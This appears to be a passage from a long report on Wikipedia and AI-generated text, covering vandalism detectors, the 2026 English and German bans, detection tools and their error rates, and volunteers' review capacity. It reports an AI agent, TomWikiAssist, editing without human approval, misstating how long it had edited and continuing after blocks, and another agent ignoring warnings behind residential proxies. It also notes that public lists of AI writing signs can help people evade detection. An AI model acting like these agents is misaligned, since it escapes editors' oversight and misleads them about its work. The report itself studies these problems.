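Most of the signals used to catch vandalism quickly are signs of carelessness. Vandals swear, misspell words, type in capitals and break the formatting. Until recently, avoiding these mistakes took some skill and time, and most people who wanted to damage a page for fun didn't bother. A chatbot can now write a correctly spelled and formatted paragraph in an encyclopedic tone for anyone who asks, so good style no longer shows that the author made an effort.

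A bot like ClueBot NG would catch a smaller share of vandalism. In the earlier example of 5,000 bad edits in 100,000, suppose half of the bad edits become fluent. If the bot catches none of these and still catches 40% of the rest, it reverts 1,000 bad edits instead of 2,000. It would still revert 95 good ones, so the share of its reverts that are wrong would rise from 4.5% to 8.7%. Loosening the threshold to 0.25% might catch a few hundred more bad edits, but it would more than double the number of wrongful reverts. Anyone who saw only the number of reverts could easily mistake the drop for a decline in vandalism.

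Missing footnotes are also becoming less useful for spotting false claims. The editor who removed Magnus's claim about Foucault after three minutes sent a standard warning about adding content without a reliable source. The claim might well have passed such a quick check if it had cited a real source that didn't contain it, like the footnotes Wiki Education kept finding.

Other signals don't depend on how well the text is written. A new account that changes numbers in thirty unrelated articles within an hour looks odd even if its edits are well written. Hoax articles still tend to have few links from established articles. The false length of the Danube would contradict other articles that give the river's length, and a program like CLAIRE could find the conflict.

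But relying more on an editor's record can be unfair to honest newcomers. Almost all of them also begin with a new account and no history, so a system that can no longer judge newcomers by their text may treat them all as suspect. Trokhymovych and colleagues worked to reduce this bias. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a vandalism model for Wikipedia's sister database Wikidata, describes similar efforts to protect anonymous users. It also warns against relying too much on automatic detection, partly because the model may do worse in underrepresented languages and because its open code could help people evade it.

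Some researchers are trying to score how an edit changes an article's meaning. Makovska, Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper (2025), whose work Bayer and Bri summarise, used a copy of the Russian Wikipedia that a government-backed project had altered to suit the state's laws and narratives. They compared the copy with the original to find examples of manipulation in fluent prose, and used these to build a score that could be added to existing vandalism tools. A model trained on one government's edits may not detect another's.

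Language models could also check new edits directly. In a test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which Bayer and Bri also review, models were 64% accurate at recognising edits that broke the neutrality policy, where guessing would score 50%. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones are probably much better. They would need to be, because people made about 700,000 edits to existing pages on English Wikipedia in the last week of January 2026, and at that rate a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of good edits would produce nearly 7,000 false alarms a week.

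## Human authorship: what Wikipedia forbids and whether the reasons hold

Because chatbots write fluently, fluent prose is now a poor sign that the writer took care, and many Wikipedia editors want to know who wrote a passage as well as whether it is true. On 20 March 2026, the English edition prohibited most uses of language models in articles. Wikipedia's verifiability and neutrality policies apply regardless of who wrote the text, but the new rule can exclude an accurate, properly sourced paragraph because a language model wrote it.

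### Six practices with one name

People use "AI-generated" for practices that differ in where the facts come from, who words them and whether anyone checks the result.

The oldest practice is filling in a template from data tables, as rambot did. Lsjbot, a program that Sverker Johansson developed for the Swedish edition, had produced 2.7 million articles this way by 2014, mostly about species, rivers and mountains. A mistake in its template or data can recur in thousands of articles, but the operator can correct them all with the same program.

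Machine translation starts from an article that people have already written and sourced, but the program can still change the meaning, and it carries over any errors in the original. Even copyediting can change the meaning. A model asked to tighten a sentence might turn "may have caused the fire" into "caused the fire", which the cited source doesn't support.

A person can also ask a model for a draft and then check it. In December 2022, the editor Richard Knipel used ChatGPT to write the first version of the article "Artwork title". Wikipedia's information page on large language models still listed the article as surviving in June 2026. Unreviewed output is far riskier. The same page describes a prompt about the greater-toothed pademelon, an animal that doesn't exist. Gemini replied that the animal lives in Queensland's wildlife preserves and is shy and nocturnal.

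An AI agent goes further still, because it can choose which pages to edit and publish the changes without a person approving them.

| Practice | Source of the facts | Source of the wording | English rule since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot filling a template | A data table | A person, once | The bot needs approval |
| Machine translation | Another edition's article | A program | Allowed from other Wikipedias, with checks |
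| Copyediting | A human editor | Mostly the editor | Allowed for basic changes to one's own text |
| Checked draft | A model, then a person's check | A model | Prohibited |
| Unreviewed output | A model | A model | Prohibited, with fast deletion in clear cases |
| AI agent | A model | A model | Prohibited, and unapproved bots face a block |

### An agent edits Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several, including one on Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes that article as competent and formatted well enough to pass a casual review. Volunteers who check new pages recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March.

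The account then posted that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. Its user page included a promise to "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its additions. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

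Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages. When an editor asked on the agent's talk page what its purpose had been, it answered at length and named its alleged operator. A second attempt to stop it with the string failed, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code since the first attempt. The agent posted a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, after which it lost access to the talk page too.

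The agent wrote in a blog post, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*, that its operator told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made changes without human approval. It described the edits as "cited and accurate". It also mentioned weeks of editing, which doesn't match the dates in The Wikipedian. An agent's account of its own work needs checking like any other machine-written text.

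The case exposed two gaps in the rules. Wikipedia's restrictions on bots mainly targeted fast, high-volume editing, but TomWikiAssist worked at a human pace. The promise of responsibility also meant nothing unless editors could identify the person responsible, and they could not be sure the agent had given the right name. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's identity, so editors could not simply investigate in public.

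On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Some editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent. One replied that it made no difference, because editors would have to treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way.

### How the English rules tightened

In 2023 the community considered a ban too harsh, since language models could help editors work faster. Some editors already wanted to advise against machine-written drafts even after human review, because ChatGPT was so good at producing plausible falsehoods. Others, including Knipel and the longtime editor Andrew Lih, worried that Wikipedia was developing a knee-jerk resistance to change.

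Wikipedia's first major restriction on AI-generated text came in August 2025, when editors extended "speedy deletion" to articles that were clearly the unreviewed output of a language model. Administrators could already use this process to delete obvious problems such as gibberish without the usual discussion, which takes about a week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* says the evidence can be either a leftover message to the user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or a clearly false citation, such as a link to a work that doesn't exist or a paper on beetles in an article about computer science.

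Ilyas Lebleu helped to write the criterion and is a founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who find and remove bad machine-written text. Lebleu argued that anyone who leaves a chatbot's message in an article probably hasn't checked the rest, but also called speedy deletion a "band-aid" because most machine-written articles don't contain such obvious clues.

A guideline followed on 24 November 2025: "Large language models should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (Willison, 2025). It covered only new articles. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, under this guideline and the speedy deletion criterion together, anyone adding machine-written text was expected to review it. An editor could therefore still add a machine-written paragraph to an existing article after checking it.

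An attempt to expand the guideline failed, though the editor who closed the discussion found that participants agreed something better was needed. Lebleu then proposed a new version with help from AI Cleanup. It passed on 20 March 2026 by 40 votes to 2, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Lebleu said that reports about language models had been overwhelming editors and cautious optimism was giving way to "genuine worry".

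Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing and use some of the suggestions after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English if they follow separate guidance.

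The copyediting exception originally covered "refinements". Within a week it covered only "basic copyedits", the wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The information page on language models interprets this as correcting spelling, punctuation and formatting, and making a few minimal changes such as removing redundant words or splitting a long sentence. Substantial rephrasing counts as rewriting. The page isn't a policy, but it shows how narrowly some editors read the exception.

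Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation requires inline citations to reliable sources for claims that others are likely to challenge. A translator may keep the raw output on a personal or draft page, but must tag it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

The prohibition doesn't cover indirect help. An editor can ask a model to find repetition in a long article, criticise a paragraph or suggest an outline, then decide what to write.

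Under the March guideline, style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions, because some people naturally write like a language model. Editors should also consider whether the text follows the core content policies and look at the person's recent edits.

By June 2026, Wikipedia also had a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which lets editors revert a batch of contributions by someone with an established history of AI use without reviewing each one. They can do this only if the person is blocked for AI use, is inactive or has agreed to the clean-up, or if a public discussion has approved it. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of ones that were very likely machine-written. Any editor can restore the removed text after checking it and its sources, and then becomes responsible for it.

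### The German ban and more permissive editions

The German edition's editors had voted for a ban a month earlier. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the vote ended on 15 February with 208 in favour and 108 against. Several opponents thought such a far-reaching decision should need a two-thirds majority, which the proposal would have missed by three votes.

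| | English edition | German edition |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or rewriting articles | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Corrections | Basic copyedits to one's own writing | Spelling and grammar |
| Translation from other editions | Allowed after checks | Allowed after a full check |
| Discussion pages | Editors may hide obviously generated comments | The ban applies |
| Machine-written sources | Unreliable unless a reputable publisher has checked them | Excluded if recognisable |
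| Evidence for sanctions | More than writing style | Very clear evidence, and no block in cases of doubt |

A strict reading of the rule on sources would bar the German edition from citing a sound, peer-reviewed paper because a language model had helped to word it. heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* points out that many reputable journals now let researchers use language models if they disclose it.

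Other editions are more open to automation. The Vietnamese edition lets bots create articles, and the Korean edition has approved an AI tool. Bots such as Lsjbot created nearly all of the 6.1 million articles on the Cebuano edition, which serves a language of the Philippines and has only 245 active users, or one for about every 25,000 articles. The bots generated these articles from data tables, so they are weak evidence about the reliability of language models, but they do show that a community can accept far more text than its members could read.

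### The argument for a ban

Supporters of the English and German rules make several points that fit together into one argument:

1. Text from language models often breaks the core content policies.
2. Reviewers can't cheaply tell the good text from the bad.
3. A clear rule costs less than judging every passage separately.
4. An encyclopedia written by people has a value of its own.

If machine-written text is often bad and slow to check, a ban saves volunteers' time. The value of human writing is a separate reason for a ban, and it would still apply if models made no mistakes and checking took no time.

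### Errors and better models

There is good evidence that machine-written text often breaks Wikipedia's rules when nobody has checked it carefully. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles that Wiki Education reviewed failed verification. Models can also write one-sided accounts that sound neutral, or follow a copyrighted source too closely.

The guideline's stated reason for banning text written by models is that it "often violates" content policies, but this may stop being true as models improve. Lebleu said in 2025 that editors could revisit their decisions as the technology changed, but the guideline doesn't specify how reliable models would have to become. They shouldn't have to be perfect, because people also misread sources. A fair test would give current models and human newcomers the same topics, then have editors check the results without knowing which was which.

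Jimmy Wales expects progress but doesn't want models to write articles yet. In June 2026 he said newer models invent fewer facts but the problem remains "very, very bad", according to TechCentral.ie's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026). He thought agents could still help by alerting editors to obscure news. In BBC Science Focus' *How AI could soon be used by Wikipedia, according to its founder*, he said of machine-written drafts, "I wouldn't say absolutely never, but at least not in the short run."

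Wales has been more willing than many editors to try AI for other work. In July 2025 he suggested using a language model to help review new articles, and gave an example from ChatGPT. Editors replied that the example was full of mistakes, according to 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI*. The example weakened his case, though one bad review by a 2025 model is weak evidence about later models.

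### Who does the checking

Wikipedia depends on an informal agreement that editors will put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who generates an article in a minute can break that agreement by leaving another editor with an afternoon of checking.

Opponents of a ban can reply that the person who publishes the text should be responsible for it, however they produced it. If an editor has opened every source and confirmed every claim, it shouldn't matter that a model wrote the first draft. But a reviewer sees only the finished text and can't tell whether the editor made these checks.

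A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to check a machine-written passage before removing it. Let *g* be the chance that the passage is good, *c* the time needed to check it, and *v* the time volunteers save by keeping a good passage instead of writing a new one. On average, checking saves time only if

$$g > \frac{c}{v}$$

Suppose checking a passage takes 30 minutes and writing a replacement takes 90. Checking then saves time only if more than a third of such passages are good. If two-thirds are bad, as in Wiki Education's sample, removing them unread is about as efficient as checking them. The times are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm of publishing errors, but it explains why volunteers might reasonably delete some good text.

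A responsible author could change this result by supplying the sentence from the source that supports each claim. Checking might then take only five minutes, which would make it worthwhile even if just 6% of the passages were good. Wiki Education already asks for such quotations when someone wants to restore flagged text. The case for placing responsibility on the author is therefore much stronger when the author has to supply this evidence than when a promise is enough.

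The English rules partly reflect this. Under the guideline, an editor who restores presumptively removed text takes responsibility for it but doesn't have to rewrite every sentence. But according to the information page, an author who tries to prove that known machine-written text meets the policies should expect others to dispute it.

### What a clear rule costs to enforce

Hannah Clover, named Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, praised the March guideline for being simple and clear. She told Adair (2026) that editors had long frowned on machine-written text and that the rule made this official (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). A patroller can now point an honest newcomer to one sentence instead of explaining what is wrong with twenty citations. If the author admits using a model, nobody has to find a specific error before removing the text.

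When an author denies that a model wrote a sentence, editors still have to judge the individual case. They are now deciding whether a model wrote the sentence instead of whether a source supports the claim, and that may be harder. Anyone with access to the source can settle whether it supports the claim, but whether a model wrote the sentence may depend on what someone did alone at a computer, and even a true denial can be impossible to prove.

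German critics raised this problem during the vote. One called the ban "well-intentioned" but unenforceable without ways to detect violations, and others expected endless arguments over suspected cases. Wrongful accusations also do harm. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience criticises the "extreme AI-purity policies" of the English and German editions and reports being wrongly accused over an article they had mostly written. This is only one side of a continuing dispute, but it shows that a rule meant to save work can also lead to new complaints.

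A ban may also lead editors to hide their use of AI. According to the information page, editors should mention a model's help in the edit summary, the short note that accompanies each change. But disclosing a prohibited draft gives others a reason to remove it. People who care about the rules will mostly either stop using models to write articles or rewrite the models' drafts themselves. Careful editors who are willing to break the rule will learn to remove the obvious traces that careless ones will still leave.

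If the ban leads editors to hide their use of AI, Wikipedia's history becomes less informative for anyone using it as a reference point. A developer could leave labelled machine-written passages out of a training set or check them more closely, but would have to guess where the unlabelled ones are. Nobody knows how much AI use the ban prevents and how much it hides, which is a reason to measure compliance before concluding that the ban has failed.

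### The value of human writing

Barkeep49, an influential English Wikipedia editor, told Adair that human authorship is important to Wikipedians. He hopes readers will see the advantages of an encyclopedia written by people. German supporters proposed "By humans, for humans" as a mark of quality. In *Jimmy Wales* (Thoma, 2026), an interview from August 2026, Wales similarly said he thinks AI still can't earn trust.

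There are practical reasons to prefer human authorship. Someone who writes an article has to decide what matters and can explain those decisions on the talk page. A volunteer who only approves machine-written drafts may learn less about the subject and have less reason to stay. Readers may also want at least one large reference work whose wording doesn't come from the same few models they use to answer other questions. These benefits are plausible but harder to measure than failed citations.

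Opponents of the ban in Germany argued that Wikipedia should judge the text itself rather than how it was written. They also noted that schools increasingly use AI, so a ban could make Wikipedia look outdated. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) raises the question of whether younger people, who already use chatbots routinely, should be able to write articles with them. If the ban discourages people who would have checked their drafts, Wikipedia loses their text and the corrections they might have made later.

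Both editions compromise on human wording by letting a model translate an entire article. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about Wikipedia, thinks the English rule isn't strict enough. A developer who wants purely human prose would need a stricter rule or an older copy of Wikipedia.

### A correct paragraph that a model wrote

Suppose an editor gives a model two local histories and asks for a paragraph about a lighthouse. The editor then reads both books, confirms every claim, adds page numbers and checks that the wording isn't too close to either source.

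The editor also has to look for missing facts and consider whether other sources disagree. If both books discuss a keeper's death and the model left it out, the paragraph could be misleadingly cheerful even though every sentence is true. Suppose the editor makes all these checks and the paragraph meets every content policy.

The high error rate of machine-written text is then no reason to reject this paragraph, because someone has already found and removed any errors. Other editors can't see that work, so the time they need to check the text is still a reason for caution. The author could save them most of that time by quoting the relevant passages from the books. A clear rule would save them the remaining few minutes too, but only if the author admits that a model wrote the text.

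Before March 2026, the editor could have added the model's paragraph to an existing article on the English Wikipedia. Both the English and German rules now prohibit this. The editor may still use the paragraph as a guide and write a new one from the books, even if all the facts end up the same. If a person had written the original for the French Wikipedia, a model could translate it into English. If someone removed the model's paragraph along with the editor's other contributions, another editor could check it and restore it with much of the model's wording intact.

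These differences are hard to justify if the only aim is to keep out errors. They make more sense as a compromise between saving reviewers' time and preserving human authorship, with exceptions for uses that editors consider worth the risk. Once the paragraph has passed a full check that others can repeat, the value of human writing is the only one of the four reasons that clearly still counts against it.

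How much that matters depends on what someone uses the encyclopedia for. The verified paragraph is as useful as a human-written one with the same facts and sources for testing a model's claims about lighthouses, but it contaminates a collection of human prose even if it is accurate. Rewriting it would take a volunteer perhaps an hour. If the editor is unwilling to do that, readers lose a correct account of the lighthouse.

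## Detection: how machine-written text is found and how often the finding is wrong

A ban on machine-written text works only if someone notices the text. On the English Wikipedia, volunteers do most of the detection by reading suspicious edits. They have help from edit filters, a warning that appears when people paste text, and detectors such as Pangram. Volunteers and software both miss some machine-written text and sometimes flag text that people wrote themselves.

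### The list of telltale signs

*Signs of AI writing*, a public list of chatbots' writing habits kept by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, traces many of these habits to the way models choose words. Because models favour what is statistically likely, they tend to replace specific, unusual facts with vague, flattering descriptions. In the page's example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry".

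The early signs of machine-written text were easy to spot. In 2023, Lebleu and other editors noticed that strange new articles shared phrases like "stands as a testament" and often ended with a conclusion, which Wikipedia articles normally don't have. By 2025 the clues were more often habits of sentence structure, such as grouping things in threes. Several of these habits together are suspicious, though one alone proves nothing. This history comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a summary of an interview with Lebleu. AI agents wrote and published the summary without a human reading it first. The older phrases still suggest that a passage dates from 2023 or early 2024.

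By October 2026 the most common signs had changed again. One was vague wording about how people and things are connected. A person would write that John Doe was the CEO of a company in 2017, but a chatbot may write that sources identified him as "associated with leadership" of it. Another was Markdown, a set of formatting codes that chatbots use and Wikipedia's software doesn't. Machine-written edit summaries had changed too. Older ones often contained emoji or began in the first person, while newer ones explained at length how the edit complied with policy, where experienced editors tend to write "ce", for "copy edit".

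Citations can also reveal machine-written text. One machine-written passage about Edmund Burke's influence on traditionalists cited page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative*, but a search of the book for "Burke" finds nothing. People make similar mistakes, though. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Wikipedia's list of Disney television films cited a paper on rat livers. Citations like this usually come from a low identification number in PubMed, a database of medical papers, rather than from AI.

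The list is public, so anyone who wants to hide a chatbot's work can use it as a checklist. Well-meaning editors can also make a machine-written passage harder to find by tidying up the stray symbols and leaving the false citations. WikiProject AI Cleanup asks them to fix the underlying fault instead.

### Behaviour and human judgement

Editors look at how text was added as well as how it reads. Le Fil IA notes that five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes would make anyone suspicious. 林 explains that a volunteer who doubts a sentence can use a tool called WikiBlame to help find who added it, then check that account's other recent additions, because the same fault may recur there. Cases too large for one person go to a public noticeboard.

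Most people are poor at telling from prose alone whether a machine wrote it. The signs page cites a 2025 study in which people did no better than chance, and another on German theses in which they recognised 57% of the machine-written texts and 64% of the human ones. Practice seems to help a great deal. In a third study, a group of expert readers identified 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones, while people who seldom used language models did only slightly better than guessing.

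*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, is meant for finding articles that show signs of machine writing, not for checking an article the reader already has in mind. Almost any long article contains a group of three or a vague attribution, so someone who starts from a suspicion will probably find something to support it.

### Filters and the paste warning

English Wikipedia added an edit filter for possible machine-written text on 5 December 2025 and another for citations that may have come from a chatbot on 16 September 2026.

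Chatbots sometimes leave obvious traces in citations. ChatGPT may add a tag with its name to the address of a page it cites, and Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok have similar tags. Gemini and Claude leave them less often, so a search for tags catches users of some chatbots more than others. A tag is close to proof that ChatGPT supplied the link, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the sentence. An editor may have written the paragraph unaided and then asked a chatbot for a source. The page history will usually show if this happened.

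A third tool, LLM Paste Check, warns people when they paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot into Wikipedia's visual editor. It has been on by default in the English edition since 24 September 2026 and in the other editions since 8 October. Because the warning appears before publication, honest newcomers can fix the problem and avoid being accused. The tool can't detect chatbot text without the hidden data, for instance if the person typed it out.

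### What a detector's score means

Detectors look at the wording itself. There are two main kinds.

Developers train a supervised detector on passages whose origin they know. They usually adjust a small language model to give high scores to the machine-written passages and low scores to the human ones. The detector can pick up any difference between the two sets, including accidental ones that come from how the developers collected the passages.

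A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples of this sort. Many of them run the passage through a language model and measure how surprising each word is, given the words before it. For a passage of *n* words, the average surprise is

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Machine-written text tends to have a low average, because models mostly choose likely words. Human-written Wikipedia articles may be a hard case, since models have seen so many of them in training that they find the style predictable too. Other zero-shot methods use different clues. One, GECScore, has a model correct the passage's grammar and measures how much changes, on the theory that people make more mistakes.

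Either kind of detector gives a passage *x* a score *f*(*x*) and flags the passage if the score reaches a threshold *τ*. By the detector's measure, a passage that scores 0.97 resembles machine-written text more closely than one that scores 0.6, but the score doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that a model wrote it. Some tools instead report the percentage of a document that they classify as machine-written, which is easy to mistake for a probability.

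As with ClueBot NG, the right threshold depends on what the flag is for. Researchers often choose the threshold with the largest gap between the share of machine-written text caught and the share of human text wrongly flagged. By that measure, a threshold that catches 90% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 15% of human text (a gap of 75 points) is better than one that catches 60% and wrongly flags 1% (a gap of 59). Someone who intends to accuse people based on the result should prefer the second.

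### Detectors on real editing tasks

Developers often test detectors on articles generated from prompts such as "Write a Wikipedia article about" some subject, but editors tend to ask models for narrower help. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on tasks that editors described in surveys. Working in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the opening paragraph of a section from retrieved material, continued a paragraph a person had begun, summarised an article for its introduction, or rewrote a biased passage in neutral terms.

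The researchers first tried four ready-made detectors on English text from GPT-4o. All four were more than 93% accurate on whole articles written from a simple prompt. On the editing tasks, they were between 47% and 73% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Detectors the researchers trained for each task did much better than zero-shot ones. The table gives average accuracy on English text. It shows a range for the zero-shot detectors because the study averages two families of them separately.

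| Task | Supervised detectors | Zero-shot detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph of a section | 86.8% | 54.1–62.7% |
| Continuing a human paragraph | 85.3% | 51.1–55.1% |
| Summarising an article | 90.9% | 57.6–64.7% |
| Making a paragraph neutral | 79.7% | 56.4–61.6% |
| Making a sentence neutral | 64.0% | 51.5–57.1% |

The results make sense because a model leaves less of its own style for a detector to find when it continues someone else's paragraph or changes a few words in a sentence.

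Even the supervised figures are a best case, because the researchers trained a separate detector for each combination of task, language and model. A patroller who opens a suspicious edit doesn't know which model wrote it or what the prompt was. Quaremba and colleagues also trained their best detector on one English task at a time and tested it on the others. It averaged 72.1% when trained on summaries and 60.5% when trained on opening paragraphs, and it was close to guessing when trained on either of the other two tasks.

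A detector trained on whole articles generated from simple prompts also did poorly on the editing tasks, where its accuracy in English never exceeded 73.3%. It had learned to rely on superficial features such as the symbols that mark section headings, which an edited sentence doesn't contain. A detector trained on the English editing tasks did well, averaging 89.7% across those tasks, simple-prompt articles, news and reviews. Developers could therefore improve their detectors by collecting more realistic examples.

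The models in the test are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be easier or harder to recognise. The study also did not include Pangram.

### Pangram at Wiki Education

Pangram is a supervised detector. In Wiki Education's check of past student work, it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT was released. Text that old is a good test for false positives, because any flag on it must be wrong.

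If a detector flags none of *n* human-written texts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 300 old texts, for example, the rate could still be 1%. Old texts may also be easier to classify correctly than new ones, since research cited on the signs page suggests that people have begun to pick up chatbots' vocabulary in speech and writing. A detector that never flagged students' work in 2021 could therefore wrongly flag work that a student wrote unaided in 2026.

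When Wiki Education began using Pangram on work in progress, the detector wrongly flagged some lists and bibliographies on participants' practice pages as machine-written. A bibliography follows a fixed format whoever compiles it, so it probably gives the detector little evidence of who wrote it.

Staff reviewed only the articles Pangram had flagged, so nobody knows how much machine-written text it missed. This makes it hard to tell why the number of flags fell after Wiki Education began warning participants about flagged text. Many participants may have stopped pasting from chatbots, which was the purpose of the warnings. Others may have learned to paraphrase the output until it passed, since paraphrasing can mislead a detector. Wiki Education could distinguish the two by checking the citations in a random sample of unflagged articles from before and after the warnings began. If participants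 were only disguising the text, citations that don't support the claims they are attached to should have become more common.

### How much machine-written text there is

The best-documented estimate for Wikipedia comes from Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff's 2024 paper, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 through two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars. They set each detector's threshold to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, a forerunner of ChatGPT. At those thresholds, the detectors flagged about 5% of the new articles.

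Brooks and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because detectors miss some machine-written text. But some of the flags could also be false. If a detector flags a share *F* of all articles, catches a share *s* of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share *a* of the human ones, the true share of machine-written articles is

$$p = \frac{F-a}{s-a}$$

With *F* at 5% and *a* at 1%, the true share would be 4.0% if the detector caught every machine-written article and 8.2% if it caught only half. The flagged 5% is therefore a reasonable central figure for that month, but it isn't strictly a minimum.

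Later estimates are higher, at about 20% of new articles and drafts at the end of 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. They can't be combined with the 2024 figure to show a trend, because they include drafts. Many drafts come from newcomers, and reviewers reject a lot of them, so the share of machine-written text could be high among drafts but much lower among the articles that readers see. The apparent fall in early 2026 may mean that people submitted less machine-written text, or that detectors recognised less of it. Interpreting either figure requires knowing which detector produced it and how often that detector was wrong at the threshold used.

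None of these figures gives the share of machine-written text in Wikipedia as a whole. Most of its articles are older than ChatGPT, and a count of new pages misses paragraphs that people add to existing pages. Such additions are also closer to the editing tasks on which detectors did badly.

### Why a score can't justify deletion

The same detector can be reliable for one group of editors and unreliable for another. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If 15% of 1,000 new drafts are machine-written, it flags 135 of those 150 drafts and eight or nine of the 850 human ones, so about 94% of its flags are right.

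Now suppose the detector checks 1,000 contributions from veteran editors, of which only 10 (1%) are machine-written. It catches nine of those and wrongly flags about ten of the other 990, so fewer than half of its flags are right.

The table repeats the calculation for the expert readers in the study cited on the signs page, and for a detector that is 85% accurate on both human-written and machine-written text. The supervised detectors were about that accurate on opening paragraphs. All the shares of machine-written text are illustrative.

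| Who or what is judging | Correct flags if 15% is machine-written | Correct flags if 1% is machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 94% | 48% |
| Expert readers: catch 90%, wrongly flag 3.3% | 83% | 22% |
| Detector: catches 85%, wrongly flags 15% | 50% | 5% |

An editor who receives a flag therefore needs to know who is under suspicion as well as what the detector found. The calculation is easiest with odds:

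$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before the flag} \times \frac{s}{a}$$

For the first detector, *s*/*a* is 90, so a veteran's contribution that starts at odds of 1 to 99 ends at 90 to 99, slightly less than even. Independent evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. If the footnotes also fail verification, and this is five times as common in machine-written text as in human text, the odds become 450 to 99, a probability of 82%. A second detector would usually add less than its own error rates suggest, because detectors trained on similar examples are likely to make the same mistakes.

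Even 94% is too low to justify deletion without discussion. If administrators deleted every flagged draft in the first example, eight or nine people in each thousand would lose work they had written themselves, before anyone had heard their side. If a flag only leads a volunteer to open the sources, those people lose nothing and the volunteer spends only a few minutes. Under the English edition's rules, a high detector score is likewise not a valid reason for speedy deletion, and volunteers are supposed to talk to a suspected editor first, asking about the text if they aren't sure.

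### When the accused editor objects

The veteran editor who reported being falsely accused over an article they had mostly written has a long editing record from before ChatGPT, which puts them in the group for which a flag is least reliable. Mixed authorship is also a problem for detectors. If a person wrote four paragraphs of an article and a chatbot polished the fifth, a single verdict of "human" or "machine" on the whole article will be partly wrong.

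An editor can also be wrongly blamed for text that was correctly flagged as machine-written. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, told Wiki Education's panel that some flags on her students' work came from machine-written text that was already in the articles they were editing. The page history can clear a student in this situation because it shows who added each sentence, but it doesn't show whether that person wrote the sentence or pasted it from a chatbot.

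Editors accused of using chatbots have a harder time defending themselves than they should. According to WikiProject AI Cleanup, people who use chatbots to write their comments tend to dismiss concerns as speculation, ask for concrete evidence and urge critics to discuss the content instead. An innocent editor would probably do the same, so a reviewer who treats these responses as signs of guilt leaves the accused with little to say in their own defense.

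Older drafts or notes would be better evidence, though few volunteers keep a record of how they wrote a paragraph.

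## Review capacity: whether volunteers can check as fast as text arrives

Review capacity is the amount of new material that a community's volunteers can check in a given time. A volunteer who suspects that a chatbot wrote a passage still has to open its sources, which takes just as long if the suspicion is wrong. If a Wikipedia edition receives 100 drafts a day and each takes 30 minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours of volunteer time a day. If the volunteers have only 40 hours, they check 80 drafts and the backlog grows by 20 a day.

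If *A* drafts arrive each day, the volunteers have *H* hours a day and each check takes *c* hours, a backlog that starts at *B*<sub>0</sub> reaches this size after *t* days:

$$B(t) = B_0 + \left(A - \frac{H}{c}\right)t$$

Starting from nothing, 7,300 drafts are waiting after a year. If volunteers take the oldest first, a new draft then waits about three months.

A language model lets people write drafts much faster, but someone still has to find the cited book and read the page. In this example, doubling the number of drafts makes the backlog grow six times as fast, because the volunteers are already checking as many as they can.

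| Situation | Drafts arriving per day | Drafts checked per day | Daily growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Drafting gets cheaper and arrivals double | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| A tenth of the volunteer hours disappear | 100 | 72 | 28 |
| Volunteers find ten more hours | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Each check takes 24 minutes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
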